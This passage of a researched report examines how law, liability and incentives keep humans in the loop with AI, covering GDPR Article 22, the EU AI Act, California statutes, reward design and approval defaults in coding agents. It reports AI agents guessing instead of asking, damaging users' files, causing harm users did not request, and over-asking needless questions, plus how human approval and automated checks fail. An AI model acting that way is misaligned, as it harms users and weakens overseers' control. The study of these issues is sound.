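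Cheaper capital can also create jobs, according to a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo cite. It compared US counties that were more or less exposed to generous depreciation allowances. Investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2% in highly exposed counties relative to less exposed ones, while wages didn't change. The study covers investment in general, and some of the jobs may have come at the expense of other counties. But it weakens the assumption that every tax break for equipment reduces employment. A firm that buys machines may expand and hire people to work with them, which is why Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo distinguish a tax on automation from a tax on all capital.

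### The reverse big push

A firm's decision to automate can also affect whether other firms can afford to keep their staff. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local economy in which workers spend part of their wages on local services, so firms that replace their staff leave one another with fewer customers. The title refers to the older "big push" theory, in which firms that invest and pay good wages create customers for one another.

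A firm can use AI to assist a full team or to replace part of it. It rents the AI by use, so the cost falls when customers disappear, but it must keep paying the team. In return, the team earns the firm more from each additional customer, for example by customising or checking the work. Keeping staff therefore pays only if there are enough customers:

*gain from keeping staff = extra margin × local demand − payroll saved by automating*

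In one of Banerjee and Wang's scenarios, automation would replace 37.5% of each team. For every $100 of a full team's payroll, outside customers provide $200 of demand and workers' wages add 61 cents per dollar. A firm with a full team earns 15 cents more per dollar of local demand than an automated one. If wages stay fixed, the choice depends on what everyone else does:

| Per $100 of full payroll | All other firms keep their staff | All other firms automate |
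|---|---|---|
| Local demand | $261.00 | $238.13 |
| Extra earnings from keeping staff | $39.15 | $35.72 |
| Payroll saved by automating | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Gain from keeping staff | $1.65 | −$1.78 |

In this scenario, each firm does better to keep its staff if more than 51.9% of firms keep theirs, and to automate if fewer do. A single firm is too small to affect local demand noticeably, so it has no reason to consider how its layoffs affect other firms.

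Expectations can then become self-fulfilling. If firms can reorganise only occasionally, a firm that expects others to automate may automate too while demand is still high, because it will be stuck with its choice after demand falls. From the same starting point, firms that expect a recovery may rebuild their teams and so cause one.

Where both outcomes are possible, the model's local economy is better off if firms keep their staff. In the scenario above, a temporary subsidy of slightly more than $1.78 per $100 of payroll would get firms to start rebuilding, and the government could withdraw it after the tipping point. If firms look ahead and remain pessimistic, the subsidy would have to last longer.

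With these numbers, however, this situation arises only if automation can replace between 35.9% and 39.2% of the team. Below that range, firms keep their staff whatever the others do, and above it they all automate. The range shrinks if wages fall when firms lay people off, since that makes it cheaper to keep a team. It also shrinks if displaced workers find new jobs nearby. In the scenario above, the automated outcome disappears if these workers quickly replace more than about 52% of their lost earnings locally.

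Banerjee and Wang chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate all of them from data. The 15-cent margin is particularly uncertain, and the whole effect depends on it. If automated firms earn at least as much from each extra customer, keeping staff loses its advantage in a large market. The model also assumes that business owners and AI providers spend their extra income outside the local economy. This may be realistic for a town whose firms pay a distant AI company, but less so for a whole country.

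### Can anyone tell which AI is pro-worker?

The economist Joshua Gans objects to promoting "pro-worker" AI because he doesn't think anyone knows what it is, though he wants technology to improve welfare and prefers it to make incomes more equal. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want pro-worker AI to both expand workers' capabilities and make their expertise more valuable. Gans points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people an expert's abilities makes those abilities less scarce, so it can expand workers' capabilities without making their expertise more valuable.

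An example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose ten experts earn $100 an hour and 20 other workers earn $40. A new tool lets all 30 do the expert work. If the hourly wage for that work settles at $70, each expert loses $30 an hour, each of the others gains $30, and the group earns $2,100 an hour instead of $1,800. If the wage settles at $55, the group earns only $1,650. The result depends on how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper, which the tool's designer may have no way of knowing.

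Gans compares tools that spread expertise to education. When few people could read and write, those who could were well paid for it, and universal schooling removed much of that advantage. Yet nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers. He expects most people to call these tools pro-worker, along with tools that make workers better at their jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, however, give clear approval only to technologies that create new tasks.

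Gans also argues that economists can't reliably predict a technology's effects. One of the proposed pro-worker tools would help teachers identify what each pupil finds difficult and suggest lessons. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect it to make teachers' work more sophisticated and say schools might hire more teachers. Gans agrees that this could happen, but says the tool might also let more people teach effectively and so reduce the premium for experienced teachers.

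Some of Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's own examples support him. They consider an assistant that guides cleaners through their work potentially pro-worker, but not the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers, although they guess the technology is much the same. They also say that a search tool for patent examiners could make the examiners' judgement more valuable, or merely save labour if it only sped up existing work. In both cases the employer's decisions matter at least as much as the design.

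Gans would start by identifying something that the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. He has few objections to the proposed policies, but sees no obvious link between them and a bias against particular kinds of AI. This criticism is fair for proposals such as building AI expertise in government, but weaker for tax reform, because unequal taxes on labour and software distort prices directly, and a government can narrow the gap without deciding which products are pro-worker. Brynjolfsson likewise prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about specific technologies, because it is hard in practice to tell technologies that complement workers from those that replace them.

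### What each side would need to show

Supporters of pro-worker AI would first need to measure how much funding goes to automation. Researchers could sample funded companies and find out whether their customers used the products to cut staff, do the same work faster or take on new work. Even a large share for automation wouldn't prove a market failure, because automation may be more useful. Supporters would also have to show that firms pass over tools that would create more value, or choose automation that wastes resources.

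To answer Gans, researchers could classify a set of tools before release, publish their predictions for pay and employment, and check them a few years later. If the predictions did no better than chance, governments would have little basis for subsidising particular designs. The most useful evidence on the reverse big push would be how much more firms with full teams earn from an additional customer, and what share of lost earnings displaced workers recover locally.

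Sceptics would need to show that the distortions are small. If the tax gap matters little, firms facing different taxes on labour should automate at similar rates. If the Tax Foundation is right about the freed cashiers, most displaced workers should soon find work of similar value. A technology's effects are hard to predict, which is a good argument against favouring particular technologies but doesn't justify taxing a handler's wages more heavily than the software that could replace the handler.

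## How do law and liability keep people in the loop?

Some laws require a human decision-maker even where software would be cheaper. Others make a decision easier to defend in court if a person signed it. Either kind of law can lead an insurer to keep claims handlers who don't improve its decisions. The insurer may also hire the cheapest reviewer the law allows, so the law's effect depends largely on whether a clerk who approves everything would satisfy it.

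### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

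An organisation can therefore have a person make each decision, or automate decisions under an exception and provide a person on request. Some decisions may be too minor for the rule, such as refusing an insurance claim for spoiled food, which might not affect the customer significantly. Refusing a claim for a burnt-down house clearly would.

Adding a human step may not stop a court from treating a decision as "solely" automated. After Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, it argued in Amsterdam that a risk team in Krakow had investigated each case manually. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the appeal court had no example of the team speaking to a driver before making a final decision. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic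 act". The court treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a case where the software and the person using its output were at different companies. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

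Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that, before this ruling, a human reviewer kept Article 22 from applying even if they usually followed the score. It says this position "may no longer be tenable". A nominal reviewer is therefore an unreliable way to avoid Article 22. The rule rewards a design in which the reviewer has information beyond the score, can reach a different answer and records that they considered the case.

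The CJEU set no threshold for how often a reviewer must disagree, and a simple threshold would work badly. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrules it in only 2% of cases, which looks much like rubber-stamping. Evidence of how the reviewer works, such as the conversations missing from Uber's case, is more informative than the disagreement rate.

Human review is impractical for some decisions. In a 2026 collective claim on the Dutch courts' website (Rechtspraak), a foundation alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Nobody could sensibly approve each ride, so if the claim succeeds, Uber would need to rely on an exception or change how the system works.

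In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could make the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks will start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing article still applies.

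### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that employers use for hiring, lenders use for credit checks, and insurers use to price life and health policies. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
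- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A person on the loop can do all of this, so Article 14 rewards a good monitoring screen and a working stop control more than an approval button. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. A system can satisfy Article 14 and still breach Article 22. For example, a bank could have a well-trained supervisor watch its lending software, but if nobody considers the individual applications, the refusals are still solely automated.

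An untrained clerk with no power to reverse a decision would not satisfy the AI Act. It is less clear whether a trained clerk who has that power but never uses it would, because the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Participants in the experiment by Xu and colleagues often accepted wrong suggestions, and making overseers aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent this.

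These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, companies that invest in better oversight do so for other reasons, including Article 22.

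### California's rules on dismissals and health care

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If employers rely "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the result. They may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the employee in writing that they relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

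Under the California law, the reviewer may corroborate a system's recommendation with either other evidence or the data the system itself used. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a stricter rule, in which the reviewer needs other evidence, such as performance reviews. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity because a broken scanner undercounted the worker's output. A manager could corroborate the recommendation by checking the same figures, without learning that the scanner was broken. The law doesn't set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to have any training.

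The law mainly rewards the design in which AI decides and a person approves, if the employer keeps a record. A brief look at the same data might count as corroborating the decision, though clicking without looking at anything does not. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could therefore have managers add a few comments and argue that the software was only one factor. If a court accepts this, the employer avoids both the corroboration and notice requirements. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

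The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes an hour at $60 and a glance takes two minutes, glancing instead saves $58. The penalty alone would deter this only if the chance of paying it exceeded about 12%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could make a large case much more expensive.

The law covers less than the bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The new law would therefore protect a driver in the same position as Uber's drivers in Amsterdam only if they counted as an employee.

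California's rule for health insurers is stricter. *Senate Bill No. 1120* (California Legislature, 2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. If the insurer refuses care, its letter to the doctor must give that professional's name and direct telephone number.

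The rule rewards insurers for using software to speed up approvals while professionals handle possible refusals, much as Allianz does with food-spoilage claims. The ban on AI decisions mentions denying, delaying and modifying care but not approving it. However, the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for professionals, so an insurer that approved requests automatically would be relying on a favourable reading of the rule.

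A doctor who signs refusals without opening the files breaks California's 2024 law, but a regulator may struggle to prove it. The law sets a maximum time for a decision, usually five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California already allowed only licensed professionals to make such refusals before the 2024 law, so requiring a qualified person doesn't by itself guarantee that they read the file.

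### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

A vendor can reduce its legal exposure by selling "decision support" and leaving the decision to a professional. If a doctor follows a bad recommendation and harms a patient, the patient can sue the doctor for negligence, and the doctor usually can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The vendor can point to a contract that told users to check every result. A 2016 US law also exempts some clinical software from medical-device rules if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

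With an autonomous product, there may be no professional to blame. The American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, says developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and carry suitable insurance. This is not a general rule of law, but a hospital could insist on it before buying.

An example with invented numbers shows how liability affects the choice between keeping a human reviewer and automating fully. Suppose an AI makes ten serious errors in 10,000 cases, and each error leads to $200,000 in damages. A vendor that carries the liability needs $200 per case to cover the damages. If the vendor instead sells the AI as decision support, and reviewers catch four of the ten errors without adding any, the remaining damages are $120 per case, which fall on the professionals or their insurers. If each review costs $100, the total is $220 per case, $20 more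 than without review.

The vendor might still prefer to sell decision support, since its own liability falls from $200 to nothing. But a customer who understood the costs would pay $220 less for that version, so the vendor would do better to sell the autonomous one. Liability therefore encourages needless human review mainly when customers underestimate the risk they take on, or when professionals carry the risk but do not choose the software.

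A "decision support" label doesn't always protect the vendor. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday, a hiring software vendor, to proceed. The applicant argued that Workday was acting as employers' agent because they had delegated screening to its software. The ruling suggests that courts may look at what the software does as well as what the vendor calls it, though it didn't find Workday liable.

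The EU's new Product Liability Directive also limits how far a vendor can avoid liability by having a person sign off on a system's output. It applies to products sold from December 2026 and treats software as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence, and a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. However, the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose loan or insurance claim was wrongly refused would have to rely on other laws.

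Liability can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in invented malpractice cases. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not lower the risk in the same way. The participants were not real jurors, but a doctor who expected juries to react this way would have a reason to follow the AI even when they had doubts.

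### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, but automation had also left them with less practice at flying by hand.

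The clerk who approves 200 claims a day could easily end up in this position. The insurer chooses the software and sets the pace, but the clerk's name is on each decision. California's rule on health insurers could create the same problem. The named professional has real authority, because no denial can take effect without them, but the employer decides how many files they must finish. Holding a doctor responsible is fair if they have time to read each file and can refuse to sign without being penalised. Otherwise, a better rule would also hold the insurer responsible for the workload.

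Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to let the public review the plan before adoption.

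The experiments described earlier support the first part of Green's argument on average, although some teams outperformed both the person and the AI alone. The second part is harder to test, because it requires knowing what agencies would have done if they couldn't promise human oversight. Even if he is wrong about the second part, his remedy is useful, because an agency that had to test its reviewers would find out whether they corrected more errors than they introduced.

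There is little direct evidence of how a human-review rule changes decisions. The best test would introduce the rule in some offices before others and compare the results. The existing evidence mostly describes how reviewers behave once they can overrule a system. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. That is a low rate for a decision based on a short questionnaire, though it doesn't show how many of the results were wrong.

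Human review worked better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a period when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. Unlike the clerk at the insurer, they had information about the call and the family that did not depend on the score. The study covers one agency, and the researchers did not assign the errors at random, but it shows that required reviewers can do more than approve a system's output.

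### Reasons, appeals and someone to answer

Defenders of human decision-makers can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that besides correcting errors, a person in the loop may have other jobs, such as justifying a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, and taking responsibility for it. On this view, someone refused a loan is owed an explanation and a chance to reply, even if a person would be no more accurate than the software.

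In the SCHUFA case, a borrower asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and wanted it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score but gave only a broad outline of how it calculated scores, citing trade secrecy. The bank couldn't have explained the score either, because it generally doesn't have that information. The CJEU was concerned that under a narrow reading of Article 22, she couldn't get an explanation from either company. It therefore made the company that calculates the score responsible for explaining it, which doesn't require a person to review every loan.

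A person who signs off on a decision can't always explain it. If a bank employee approves a refusal because the applicant's score is low, they can repeat the score but not explain it, and they may even invent a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The accountability argument for human review is therefore strongest when the reviewer knows the reasons for the decision, can consider new facts and has the power to change the result, and it is weak when the reviewer approves everything.

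Organisations could provide such a reviewer only for people who object, which would cost much less than reviewing every case. The GDPR's contract and consent exceptions work this way. But people may rarely object, in which case few decisions would reach a reviewer. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's rule on health insurers, says in InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* that US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them.

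Reviewing all 49 million denials for even two minutes each would take about 1.6 million hours. Some aren't worth that effort because the claims are duplicates or have the wrong billing code. An insurer could automate these, review refusals of treatment before they take effect, and check a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show whether patients don't appeal because they accept the decision or because appealing is too difficult.

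## How do these incentives change the design of AI products?

Incentives shape a product through its developers' decisions about how to train the model, when it should ask for permission, how to measure success and what to show the user. The evidence is strongest for training, where experiments show that changing the reward changes how an AI system works with people. Companies also publish some data on how customers respond to approval requests, but they rarely disclose how revenue or benchmark scores influenced a particular design. Much of the link between incentives and product design is therefore inferred.

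### Rewarding an answer or a question

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which means having the model attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts. Suppose an insurer's agent has to settle a claim for "everything in the fridge", and it isn't clear whether that includes medicine. Both readings are equally likely, and a program gives one point for the correct payment and nothing otherwise. An agent that guesses earns half a point on average. If nobody answers questions during training, an agent that stops to ask earns nothing, so the reward favours guessing. If someone does answer, the agent can make the correct payment and earn the full point. Rewards based on automatic checks therefore discourage questions mainly when developers leave the user out of training.

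*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in training on people's preferences, which usually rewards a model for its next reply and ignores where the conversation leads. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code based on guesses about what the user wants, and the other asks first. A language model that judged helpfulness rated the first reply higher, though its code was wrong. A test of the code gave that reply zero, but it also gave zero to the second reply, which contained no solution yet.

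CollabLLM instead scores each reply by simulating the next few turns, with a second language model playing the user:

*reward for a reply = average over simulated conversations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)*

Under this reward, the reply that asked first scored much higher. Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small, 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 18.5% higher on tasks, on average, than the same model instructed to ask questions. The gains look smaller in absolute terms, as accuracy on maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Only instructing the model to ask questions worked less well, and one participant complained that the instructed model asked the same questions "over and over".

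The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. At these rates, more than about a third of questions must be ambiguous for the training to improve the model's decisions about when to ask.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what happens when developers reward only task success. They gave an agent vague descriptions of software problems and had it find the parts of the code that needed changing. Language models played users with different preferences, such as wanting all questions at the start. The researchers scored the agent on task success, how little effort it required from the user, and how well it followed the user's preferences. An agent that gave a wrong answer without asking questions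 failed on user effort, because the user would have to find the mistake.

| Training | Task score | Low user effort | Follows preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 44 | 69 |
| Rewards task success only | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| Rewards all three | 56 | 76 | 89 |

Rewarding only task success made the agent worse at following preferences but barely changed how much effort it required from users. The same happened on a web-research task, where the preference score fell by 17 points. Rewarding task success, low user effort and preference-following together improved collaboration and left the task score almost unchanged, which suggests that developers who train only for completion may be neglecting collaboration without gaining anything. The table partly reflects how well the agent learned to please simulated users, but Sun and colleagues also report higher satisfaction among real users in a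 follow-up study on coding.

Agents from leading companies also seem to ask too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person for these facts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

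Asking about everything would also be a poor design, so the benchmark combines precision (the share of questions that were relevant) with recall (the share of missing facts that the agent obtained):

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

An agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five missing facts scores only 14.5%, because 46 of its questions are irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of facts obtained. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

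These experiments show that rewards can teach a model to ask. They don't prove that existing rewards caused commercial agents to guess, because Trinh and colleagues tested finished products without varying how the companies trained them. The researchers also kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, so the results don't show how often missing information matters in ordinary work.

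*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions. A better rule is to ask only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an agent that followed this rule satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, about six points more than one that always asked. An agent trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied only 44% while asking about five times as many questions.

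### When every handover counts as a failure

A product team judged on how many tasks its AI completes without help has a reason to avoid handing work to people, even when a person would do it better. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 80 of 100 claims, 76 of them correctly, and hands the other 20 to human handlers, who get 18 right. A new version settles ten of those 20 itself and gets five right, while the handlers get nine of the other ten right. The agent now settles 90 claims without help instead of 80, but the total settled correctly falls from 94 to 90.

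| | Settled without help | Correct overall | Handler cost at AUD 15 a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 94% | AUD 300 |
| New version | 90% | 90% | AUD 150 |

The new version scores better on the team's metric but makes four more mistakes. It saves AUD 150 of handlers' time, so it is worse for the insurer if each mistake costs more than AUD 37.50. A vendor that charges only for claims its AI settles alone would have another reason to prefer the new version.

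A product team's choice of AI agent can depend on whether it tracks only how many tasks the agent finishes or only the quality of the finished work. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents working alone with agents that shared a workspace with a person and could exchange messages. In simulated travel planning with a limit of 30 steps, a collaborative agent based on GPT-4o finished 73.5% of its plans, compared with 87.3% for the agent working alone. But the collaborative agent's finished plans were better, scoring 0.667 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.591.

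When unfinished plans count as zero, the agent working alone scores slightly higher than collaboration, 0.52 to 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation favours collaboration, 0.64 to 0.57. It is reasonable to include completion in the score because users gain little from a plan that is never finished.

With real people, every collaborative session produced a result. Users preferred that result to the work of an agent alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews, with 50 sessions for each task. The agent working alone had only the user's first request and could not learn their preferences. Shao and colleagues also did not test people working without AI, so the results show an advantage over AI alone but not over people alone. The models date from 2024, and newer agents might be better at guessing preferences or at collaborating.

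The claim that completion metrics lead companies to remove handovers is an inference, because companies seldom publish their product teams' targets. Developers do cite higher output when they promote greater autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users of a mode with fewer interruptions submitted about 25% more code changes. Those users chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive.

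### Ask every time, or only when it looks risky?

An agent can ask for approval before each action, ask only about risky ones, or act and report afterwards. Most people accept the default, so the choice of default largely determines who is in the loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode without them.

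Whether users notice a dangerous request is a better test of their attention than the approval rate, since most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic had an outside company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and swapped one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

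An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers rejected only six of the 116 that it missed, so the complementarity region was tiny. Having a person review every command as well would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

This is evidence against frequent approval requests, but it comes from a company that wanted to remove them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the automated check blocked safe ones.

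Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, people may have used manual approval for riskier work, since Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. Actions that pass the check now go ahead. When the check blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. If blocks become too frequent, Claude Code returns to manual approval. For most actions, the new default moves the user from in the loop to on the loop.

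The documented reasons for the change are users' approval habits, the safety tests and the wish to let agents work longer without interruption. An AI company may also earn more when agents do more work, but the claim that this influenced the decision is an inference.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reproduced by The Greek Courier, shows that users were already letting Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gained experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been replacing individual approvals with supervision. Some may also have wanted fewer approval requests from the start and taken time to change the setting.

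Data from outside Anthropic also show people becoming more permissive. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These changes are consistent with people reviewing less carefully, but they would also happen if the agents' code improved or developers learned to give the agents more suitable work.

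### What the reviewer can see

The wording of an approval request affects whether a person can judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, and in 31, the request didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the commands inside it. A reviewer could approve this in a second, but to check it they would have to open the script and work out what it does.

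An agent can delete a file or install software without leaving any trace in the code it delivers, so code review can miss these actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore treats the agent's code and its actions as separate things to check. It cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

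People seem to engage more with a plan than with single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. This doesn't prove that people review plans well, since they may reject a plan just to refine it, and plans may need changes more often than commands do.

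Checking time also limits what an approval step can achieve. If a session produces 100 requests and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, the user spends about 33 minutes on them. Reviewing a plan for five minutes and the few actions that are hard to undo for ten would take less than half that time. Whether this catches more errors depends on whether the plan and the selected actions include the dangerous steps.

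Shao and colleagues tested another part of the interface by keeping the agent the same and changing when people could act. In one version the person and the agent had to take turns, and in the other either could act at any time. In a small test with 20 sessions per task, travel planners and data analysts preferred the flexible version 70% of the time. A different interface can therefore make the same model better to work with. Developers plausibly neglect such improvements because solo benchmarks don't reward them, but this has not been documented.

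### What usage data say about augmentation

If incentives were pushing products towards replacing people, this might show in how customers use them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a rise in augmentation in chat from 47% to 52%, using figures from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* gives 53% for February 2026.

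Companies can also use Claude through the application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to it. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business API use, compared with about 50% of chat use. The automation share of API use later fell sharply, according to PPC Land, but partly because of how Anthropic's index classified workflows.

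Anthropic (2026) produces such measures by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. Claude classifies a conversation as augmentation if the AI complements the user and as automation if the AI works more independently. It sees only the transcript, not what happens before or after the conversation. A claims handler might ask for a finished letter in one message, then spend half an hour correcting it, and the conversation would look like automation. Another might exchange 20 messages with Claude to do work that a colleague used to do, and the conversation would look like augmentation.

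API data are even harder to interpret. An insurer's software could send Claude a claim, then either show the answer to a handler as advice or pay the claim immediately. The request might be identical in both cases, so the transcript can't show whether a person is in the loop.

The chat figure can also change without anyone changing how they work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding is moving from chat to the API. Suppose 40% of coding chats and 60% of other chats are augmentation. If coding falls from half of all chats to 30%, the overall augmentation share rises from 50% to 54%. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) changed the sampling and grouped chat with another product, Cowork, which makes longer comparisons even harder. The index shows that both kinds of use are common, but a rise of a few points is little evidence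 of how incentives affect design.

### Customers who want people back in the loop

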